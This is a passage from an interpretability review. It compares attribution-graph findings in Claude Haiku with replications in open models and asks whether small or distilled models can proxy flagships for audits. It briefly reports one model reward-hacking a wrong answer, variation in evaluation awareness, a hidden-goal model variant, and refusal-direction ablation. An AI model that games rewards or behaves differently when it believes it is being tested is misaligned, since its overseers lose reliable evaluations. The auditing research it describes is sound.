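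To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for its rhyme and adding those from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, a large effect given that they normally rhyme only about 60% of the time. To test for backward planning, the researchers took the second lines written with and without this steering, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model finish them. If the steered model had written its line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when finishing that line. But it produced the new rhyme about equally often with both.

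They did find planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had features for a specific upcoming word, such as a feature for "night" just before it wrote "in the night". When steered with such features on children's stories, models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that suited the word.

In the clearest case of backward planning, the planned word affects only the word before it. When the 14-billion-parameter model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", its features for "accountant" are already active. Removing these features made "an" less likely. Strengthening them fivefold helped the smaller models that had wrongly chosen "a". When the researchers froze all the other features, strengthening the "accountant" features hurt as often as it helped, so these features work largely through separate features that promote "a"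 or "an".

### A failed replication on smaller models

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the Haiku steering experiment on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the two smallest Qwen-3 models, using six open cross-layer transcoders. All were base models, not fine-tuned as assistants. For seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, Jacopin suppressed the features for the natural rhyme and injected one for a different rhyme, at one prompt position at a time.

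In Haiku, the intervention worked only at the line break, but in these models it had no effect there. It worked only at the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyming word, or in one case a token earlier. Only two combinations, one on Gemma and one on Llama, gave the injected word enough probability to change the text (0.48 and 0.85). An effect at the last token is weak evidence of planning, because the model predicts the next word directly from that position. Random features also had their largest effects there, although these were far weaker.

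The prompts ended right before the rhyme, so the models had nothing left to plan. Jacopin therefore stopped the prompt at the line break, steered there, and let the models write the whole line, collecting 8,640 lines. On Gemma, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, compared with none without steering. But the rhyme did not change to match, as in the typical line "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with the original "about".

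The number of lines ending in the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but some of those lines simply repeated the injected word. Among lines that did not contain that word, the number ending in the new rhyme fell from 17 to zero.

Jacopin may have steered with the wrong features. Anthropic found Haiku's planned-word features by tracing a graph back from the rhyme, whereas Jacopin searched for features that directly promote rhyming words, which may not be the ones that represent a plan. Jacopin's stated reason for not tracing graphs is that no tool could compute them for these dictionaries on consumer hardware. This is doubtful, because Hanna and colleagues had already traced Gemma 2 2B with what appears to be one of the same six dictionaries, and their library can run that model on a 15 GB graphics card, slightly smaller than Jacopin's 16 GB card.

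Jacopin answered the objection differently, using activation patching, which needs no dictionary. Jacopin recorded the model's complete internal state, at every layer, at the line break in one poem, then copied it into the same position while the model read another. The two poems in each pair were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme for the fourth.

The copied state changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines on Gemma, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. The state at the line break differed between the two poems, so it contains some information about the word that sets the rhyme, but Gemma does not seem to use that information to choose its own rhyming word.

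This is strong evidence against a plan stored at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, but weaker evidence against planning in general. The patch leaves the last word of the third line untouched, so Gemma could still get the rhyme from that word, much as Qwen does. The experiment also lacks a positive control, since Jacopin has not shown that the same patch changes the rhyme in any model known to plan at the line break.

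### Signs of a plan at the line break in other models

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B that is active on words rhyming with "night". It is also active on the line break after the first line of a couplet, where a plan would be useful, but not on the one after the second line. Steering at the line break or at the word before it can change the rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was no more active on the line break after its own rhyme than on words from a different rhyme family. Either Llama does not store the rhyme at the line break, or it stores the rhyme there in a way this feature doesn't capture. The researchers call these observations suggestive, and the comparison rests on one feature per model.

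For *Where's the Plan?* (2026), researchers trained probes on models from the Qwen-3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, using 1,200 couplets written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They compared the accuracy of probes at the line break with that of probes at the first word of the next line. Higher accuracy at the line break suggests that the model gathers information about the rhyme there. The difference was 0.38 in Gemma 3 27B. In the Qwen and Llama families, only the largest model showed a clear difference.

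Probes can detect information that a model doesn't use, as seems to happen at the line break in Jacopin's patching experiment. Hanna and Ameisen give the simpler example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6. Its future tokens are easy to predict, but it does no planning.

### Addition

Haiku adds two-digit numbers along parallel paths, one for the rough total and one for the last digit. The evidence for a helix, which attribution graphs don't show, comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025). In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they studied the same task without a dictionary in three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They found that the models represent a number $a$ as a combination of its size and its position on several circles:

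$$\left[\,a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\,\right], \quad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The numbers 36 and 46 are at the same point on the circle with period 10, so that circle represents the last digit. The size $a$ and the circle with period 100 represent roughly how large the number is. The Haiku graph has separate paths for these same two kinds of information.

The open-model result therefore partly supports the Haiku finding. The two results agree on what information the model uses but not on the operation it performs, since the Haiku graphs show features that work like entries in a lookup table. The difference could come from the models or from the dictionary. Tracing one of the three open models on the same sums with a transcoder would help to show which. If the graph again showed a lookup table, the dictionary would be the likely cause.

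### A check against a known mechanism

The greater-than task on GPT-2 Small tests the method rather than a Haiku finding. In the 2023 account of the task, individual neurons promote every year after the starting year and suppress every earlier one. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares this rule with the roughly 590,000 features of a cross-layer transcoder.

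The researchers picked the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely outputs in the graph for 1711. They then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years and measured how strongly each feature promoted each possible ending year.

The most influential features promoted larger numbers, but few followed the known rule. Some were active only for starting years near 11. Another promoted years above about 60 whatever the starting year, so it would push the model towards 62 even for a war that began in 1790. A fairly influential feature did the opposite of the task, promoting small numbers whenever the starting year was below 27. A reader of this graph would learn that GPT-2 favours larger numbers, but would probably not work out the rule.

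Part of the mismatch may come from the choice of prompt. The 2023 analysis combined results from many prompts, while Goodfire selected its features from a single one, which it acknowledges favours features specialised for 11. Selecting features from graphs for many starting years would show whether the dictionary contains broader greater-than features. Goodfire also measured only what each feature promotes, and did not report removing features to see whether GPT-2's answers changed.

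### Shared multilingual features

Haiku uses many of the same features for the same question in different languages. Hanna and colleagues tested whether Gemma 2 2B also separates concepts from language, using the Spanish sentence "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al". Gemma normally continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the Spanish features to minus two times their normal value, it continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed and the subject stayed the same, but they again tested one prompt.

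Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, offer much broader evidence. They trained their own GPT-2-style models (12 layers, about 178 million parameters) on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with the share of English ranging from 20% to 90%. They trained the dictionaries on equal amounts of text in each language so that the dictionaries would not favour English.

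For each feature, they counted the sequences in each language on which it was active and turned the counts into shares $p_l$. The multilingual score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5} \sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l$$

A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, one split evenly between two languages scores 0.43, and one spread evenly over all five scores 1. The average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the output. This is consistent with a model that turns words into shared concepts and then back into a particular language. The pattern held for every mixture of languages and also appeared in Llama 3.2 1B, but not in models with only four layers.

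The middle layers of a model trained without any English also shared features across languages in the same way. That rules out the idea that models share features only because they translate everything into English. Running this control on Haiku would require retraining it.

A high score doesn't prove that a feature represents a shared concept, because a feature for numbers or punctuation would also be active in every language. The attribution graphs add evidence for shared concepts by showing clusters of multilingual features contributing to specific answers, for instance on prompts about seasons or opposites. However, the circuits in the graphs for choosing words like "the" remained largely specific to one language. Harrasse and colleagues could also replace the output language with another by changing a small set of features in the last layers, which is consistent with late, separate language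 features.

### Known names and refusals

Before Anthropic published the Haiku graphs, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found sparse autoencoder features in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models that were active on names the model knew facts about, and others that were active on names it did not know. Strengthening the unknown-name features made the chat model decline questions about famous people, and strengthening the known-name features made it invent facts about unknown people.

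This result agrees with the Haiku finding on what the model represents and what effect that representation has. It also goes further, since activating the "unknown name" features in Haiku was not enough to make it decline the Michael Jordan question. But the result doesn't test the rest of the Haiku circuit, in which the model declines by default and known names switch that default off. A graph of a single Gemma prompt would not show this either because, like the Haiku graphs, it would leave out suppressed features.

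The evidence about refusals is similar. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, removing one direction from the residual stream stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. That direction resembles Haiku's general "harmful request" features. The experiment doesn't show whether features for many specific harms feed into this direction, as they do in the Haiku account of how fine-tuning produces refusal.

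Researchers could combine the two methods. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting a graph from a direction that stands for an action, such as refusing, instead of from one output word. Researchers could try this first with the known refusal directions in open models. The jailbreak that Arora and colleagues traced in Llama 3.1 8B suggests that such work is feasible on open models.

### Three reasons for a mismatch

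When a Haiku finding does not appear in an open model, the model may lack the ability, it may do the task in another way, or the dictionary may not capture the mechanism. Researchers can tell these explanations apart with three tests, run in order.

A mechanism found in Haiku can be looked for in another model only if that model shows the same behaviour. Jacopin left Llama 3.2 1B out of the patching experiment because it rhymed on at most 8% of the poems. Hanna and Ameisen could not study behaviour like Haiku's unfaithful reasoning in Qwen-3, because models of up to 14 billion parameters struggle with such complex tasks.

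If the model can do the task, patching shows whether the mechanism is where researchers expect it. Because the patch copies everything at that position, a missing feature can't explain a negative result. A negative result still doesn't identify the mechanism the model uses instead. The Qwen-3 couplets are more informative about the mechanism, because researchers traced the late lookup of the rhyme and confirmed parts of it by intervention.

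Steering with features is useful only then. If patching changes the answer and steering doesn't, the problem is probably the dictionary or the choice of features. That choice can make a large difference. On the smallest Qwen model, injecting a different feature raised Jacopin's effect from 3.5 times the baseline to nearly 34,000 times, although the target word's probability was still under 1%.

| Can the model do the task? | Does patching the expected position change the answer? | Does steering with features there change it? | Likely explanation |
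| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Not informative | Not informative | The model lacks the ability |
| Yes | No | No | The model uses another mechanism, or another position |
| Yes | Yes | No | The dictionary or the choice of features missed it |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The finding recurs |

Software errors can also produce false positives. Jacopin's earlier code read activations from the wrong point in the model, so rhyme features appeared active at the last token. At the correct point, their activation was exactly zero. Jacopin found the mistake by checking whether the dictionary could reconstruct the MLP's output from the activations the code was reading. This check takes little effort and would be worth doing in any replication.

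The rhyming evidence for Gemma 2 2B now points to another mechanism or another position. Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B are better candidates for having a plan at the line break, but nobody has reported running Jacopin's patching test on them. If patching changed the rhyme in either model, the result would also supply the missing positive control.

### The findings compared

| Haiku finding | Open models tested | Result | Strength of evidence |
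| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-step recall | Gemma 2 2B | Recurs, with shortcuts alongside | Strong for this model, though the 73% includes swaps of the answer's own features |
| Holding a rhyme in advance | Qwen-3 8B and 14B, Gemma 2 9B | Recurs; steering at the end of the first line can change the rhyme | Moderate |
| Building a line towards the rhyme | Qwen-3 up to 14B | Little sign of it beyond short phrases | Moderate |
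| Planning at the line break | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen-3 0.6B and 1.7B | Not found | Strong for Gemma, where patching agrees; weak for the others |
| Parallel paths in addition | Three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters | Same kinds of information, different operation | Indirect, from a method without a dictionary |
| Shared multilingual features | GPT-2-style models, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B | Recurs, even without English in training | Moderate to strong, with few interventions on individual concepts |
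| Known and unknown names | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | The features recur; the default refusal remains untested | Moderate for the features, weak for the circuit |
| General "harmful request" features | 13 chat models up to 72 billion parameters | One direction controls refusal | Strong for the direction, weak for how specific harms feed into it |

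## Whether a small model can stand in for its flagship

The Haiku findings recur unevenly in other companies' models, but a developer can trace a closer relative of its flagship, namely its own small model. This would save a lot of computing, because dictionaries for larger models take far more compute to train. The argument for using the small model as a proxy has three steps:

1. A developer trains its small and large models on much the same data, with much the same methods.
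2. Models that share data and methods learn the same mechanisms.
3. A graph of the small model therefore describes the large one.

Outsiders can't check the claim that Claude models share training data. Sharing is more plausible for pretraining than for fine-tuning, which a developer may do differently for each model. Even if two models share a mechanism, a researcher still has to work out which parts of the large model correspond to those in the small model's graph.

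The case for using a small model as a stand-in also depends on how the developer made it. The developer can train it separately alongside the flagship, or distil it by training it to imitate the flagship's output probabilities. Outsiders often don't know which method the developer used.

### Models trained alongside each other

The research group EleutherAI trained all of its open Pythia models on the same dataset, so the claim about shared data holds for them. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their circuits consist of attention heads and MLP layers rather than features.

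One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the 160-million-parameter model, some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. The models up to 2.8 billion parameters use the same steps, with small differences. For instance, the 160-million model doesn't use one type of head that the larger ones use to detect repeated names.

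Larger models generally used more components for the same task. Within one model, heads also lost their roles during training and other heads took over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. A graph of a small Pythia model could therefore show which steps to look for in a large one, but not which components perform them.

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and they warn that complex tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. The indirect object identification task, in which the model must choose between two names, also depends on how heads choose where to attend, which attribution graphs leave out.

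Sometimes the small model can't do the task at all. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) studied how Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models answer multiple-choice questions. The 70-billion-parameter model chose the correct letter 68% of the time, while the 7-billion model did so 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. The 7-billion model reached 32% when scored on the text of the answers instead, so it had some of the knowledge but could not use it to choose the correct letter.

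On multiple-choice questions, 45 components of the 70-billion-parameter model supplied 80% of the direct effect favoring the correct letter, including heads that attend to that letter and copy it. Tracing the 7-billion-parameter model would have revealed no such mechanism. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that it appeared only at scale because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard. A developer can find this kind of gap with an ordinary accuracy test before drawing any graphs.

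The Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen traced are an intermediate case. On sentences like the one about the accountant, the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models always chose "a". Larger models correctly chose "an" more often, but the rate passed 80% only at 14 billion parameters. In a similar test, models had to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Those below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained, but still wrote "are".

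Even models that did badly had features for the word they were about to need. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had far fewer of these features active when they wrongly chose "a" than when they correctly chose "an", while the 14-billion-parameter model had many active in both cases. A researcher could therefore find a weak, early version of the large model's mechanism in the 4-billion-parameter model, especially by tracing its correct answers. But they could not tell from the small model's graph alone that the mechanism becomes reliable at 14 billion parameters.

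*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) extends the comparison to 72 billion parameters, though only with probes. It reports that within each of four Llama and Qwen families, larger models carried more information about the rest of their response. The pattern did not hold across families, which is a reason to prefer a small model from the flagship's own family to one from another company.

Two models can also have the same mechanism to different degrees. Haiku shares more of its features between languages than a smaller model does, and Lindsey and colleagues found the difference especially clear for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, which don't share an alphabet. Someone relying on the smaller model might wrongly predict that changing a concept in English would not change Haiku's answer in Chinese. Some of the difference may come from the feature dictionaries, since each model needs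 its own.

### Matching features between models

To apply a small model's graph to a large one, a researcher has to find the large model's version of each feature. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, do this with an affine map between the two residual streams:

$$h_{\text{large}} \approx A\, h_{\text{small}} + b$$

The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ translate any direction in the small model, such as a probe, a steering vector or a sparse autoencoder feature, into the large one. Translated probes and steering vectors worked nearly as well as ones made for the large model. Starting a large model's sparse autoencoder from a translated one reduced the compute needed for training by up to 50%. But features for meaning and text structure transferred differently, so we can't assume that every part of a graph will translate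 equally well.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses a single sparse autoencoder for Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 models. For 590 candidate features, the researchers compared the texts that activated each feature most strongly in different models. The median overlap was 0.57, where 1 means identical sets of texts. This shows that the models represent many of the same concepts, but they could still use them in different computations.

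### Predicting a large model's circuit

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, come closest to testing a small model as a proxy for a large one. They score how important each attention head and MLP layer in the small model is for a task, then use a learned matrix to predict the scores of the large model's components.

To test a prediction, they keep the large model's top-scoring components and replace the other components' activations with those from an altered prompt. They then measure how much of the model's performance remains for circuits of different sizes. The table gives the results for a multiple-choice task. We calculated the last column, which shows how far the prediction closes the gap between a random mapping and a direct search of the large model.

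| Small → large model | Random mapping | Prediction from small model | Direct search of large model | Prediction ÷ direct search | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3, 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
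| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

The ratio that Shao and colleagues report in the fifth column makes the Qwen results look better than they are, because a random mapping gets about a quarter of the direct search's score. The Qwen predictions add little beyond that. The 103% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama is also less impressive than it looks, because the direct search did poorly on that model. The predictions scored about the same on the 8-billion-parameter model, where the direct search did twice as well. The table also uses the best of up to three training set-ups for each pair, which favours the method.

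The small model's circuit did help on Llama, though. Across six tasks, predictions from the 1-billion to the 3-billion model averaged 0.44 even when the researchers trained the matrix without the tested task. Matching components only by relative depth did no better than a random mapping on any task, so the matrix learned something that researchers could not get from the models' architecture alone.

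Learning the matrix requires intervening in the large model on many prompts, so this method suits a developer, or an evaluator with access to the weights. The test covers only whole components in models of up to 8 billion parameters, and nobody appears to have published the same test on attribution graph features.

### Distilled models

A distilled model might seem a better proxy, because its training directly rewards it for behaving like the flagship. In the standard method, the student minimises the difference between its output probabilities and the teacher's:

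$$L = D_{KL}\left(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}\right)$$

This loss depends only on the outputs, so a student that computes the same probabilities in a different way gets the same score. Distillation therefore does not guarantee that the student copies the teacher's mechanisms.

*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compares the 12-layer GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer student initialized from every other layer of GPT-2. On a task like the one with John and Mary, GPT-2 chose the right name 94.8% of the time and the student 35.2%, worse than guessing between the two names. None of the student's heads had taken over the name-mover role.

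The student kept another circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. It gave valid years 87.7% as much probability as GPT-2 did. A head in the student's layer 4 did the job of a head in GPT-2's layer 9, and the two heads' attention patterns had an average correlation of 0.945. A researcher who traced the student to learn about GPT-2 would get the comparison step right but the name task badly wrong.

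The loss of the name circuit may have more to do with depth than with distillation. The smallest Pythia model also has six layers and did not learn the name task, even though EleutherAI trained it separately, without distillation. A fair comparison would need a distilled model and a separately trained one of the same shape, but none of these studies includes both.

A student can also depend more heavily than its teacher on a mechanism they share. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) traced how GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 continue a sequence of numbers. Both have a head that detects the numbers, but removing it cut GPT-2's performance by 33% and the student's by 88%. A developer who used the student to predict the effect of disabling this head in the teacher would greatly overestimate it. The student had also merged the work of two MLP layers into one.

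Haskins and Adams propose an alignment score, where 1 means that matching components do similar things and matter equally. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its 4-billion-parameter student scored 0.98 on number sequences. But GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 scored 0.92 on the name task, even though the paper's results imply that the student preferred the wrong name on average. A high score alone therefore does not justify using a student as a proxy.

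A developer could try to train the student to be a better proxy. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) describes training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to match particular attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter one on a task that involves keeping track of objects. The method requires knowing the teacher's circuit beforehand, so it can't replace tracing the flagship to find unknown mechanisms.

### Which audit questions a small model could answer

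A small model is most useful for studying skills that both models have. Haiku and Anthropic's 18-layer model add numbers with similar families of features, so a developer could reasonably start with a small Claude model when studying how a larger one adds. Fine-tuning may not change such skills much, since Prakash and others, cited by Shao and colleagues, found that it often strengthens existing mechanisms instead of replacing them.

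| Question about the flagship | Could a small sibling help? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How does it add two numbers? | Probably | Models of different sizes use similar features |
| Does it recall a fact in two steps? | Probably | Gemma 2 2B and Haiku have similar graphs |
| Does it plan a sentence ahead? | Only if the sibling can do so too | Planning grows with size in Qwen-3 |
| Why did it misreport a tool's result? | Only by suggesting a hypothesis | The sibling may do the arithmetic but lack the habit |
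| Did fine-tuning give it a hidden goal? | Very unlikely | The goal depends on the flagship's own training |

When a smaller model is used to look for a hidden goal in its flagship, its training matters more than its size. Ordinary Haiku is the same size as the hidden-goal variant of Haiku, but a graph of it would not reveal the variant's goal because it never went through the variant's extra training. A smaller model without that training would not reveal the goal either.

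Smaller quirks can be just as specific to one model. Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 for the area of a triangle because training had rewarded that wrong answer. A smaller model in the same family would have the same problem only if its training included the same mistake. Evaluation awareness also varies between closely related models, as the UK AI Security Institute found when it compared Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6.

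If a developer finds a bad disposition in its small model, and the flagship shared fine-tuning data with that model, the same data may have affected the flagship, so the developer should check the flagship next. The absence of the disposition in the small model would be very weak evidence that the flagship is free of it.

### An experiment to test a proxy

Researchers could test a proxy on Gemma 3, because both the 4-billion and 27-billion models have published transcoders for every layer. The aim would be to predict the effects of interventions in the large model from graphs of the small one:

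1. Choose about 100 prompts, including some that only the large model handles well. Dropping those would make the proxy look better than it is.
2. Trace the small model and write down a prediction for each prompt before touching the large one. For the Dallas prompt, the prediction might be that replacing Texas with California halfway through the model changes the answer to "Sacramento".
3. Make the change in the large model without using its dictionary. Researchers can record activations on prompts about each state, subtract the Texas average from the California average, and add the difference to the residual stream. They should let attention respond to the change, and repeat the test with random directions of the same size.
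4. Have one group make predictions from the prompts and outputs alone, and another from graphs of the large model itself.

If $s$ is the share of correct predictions, the value of the proxy is

$$P = \frac{s_{\text{small graph}} - s_{\text{no graph}}}{s_{\text{large graph}} - s_{\text{no graph}}}$$

Suppose people with no graph get 50 of 100 predictions right, people with the small model's graphs get 65, and people with the large model's graphs get 80. Then $P$ is 0.5, and the small model provides half the benefit of tracing the large one. Without the no-graph group, the small model would seem to provide 65/80, or 81%, of the benefit. If the large model's graphs don't improve predictions, the experiment can't measure how well the small model substitutes for it.

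The predictions should also distinguish between rival mechanisms. Most models that recall facts in two steps would pass the Sacramento test. Rhyming is more informative, because Haiku stores its planned word at the line break, while the Qwen-3 models attend back to the end of the first line. A small model's graph would point to one of these positions, and copying activations into each position of the large model would show whether the graph was right.

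Researchers could compare the two kinds of small model by distilling one from the large model, training another of the same shape separately on the same data, and calculating $P$ for each. They could then repeat the experiment after fine-tuning a hidden goal into the large model. The separately trained model should not have learned the goal, so any sign of it in that model's graphs would be a false alarm. If the goal appeared in the graphs of a model distilled from the fine-tuned one, developers would have some reason to use distilled models to look for dispositions as well as skills.
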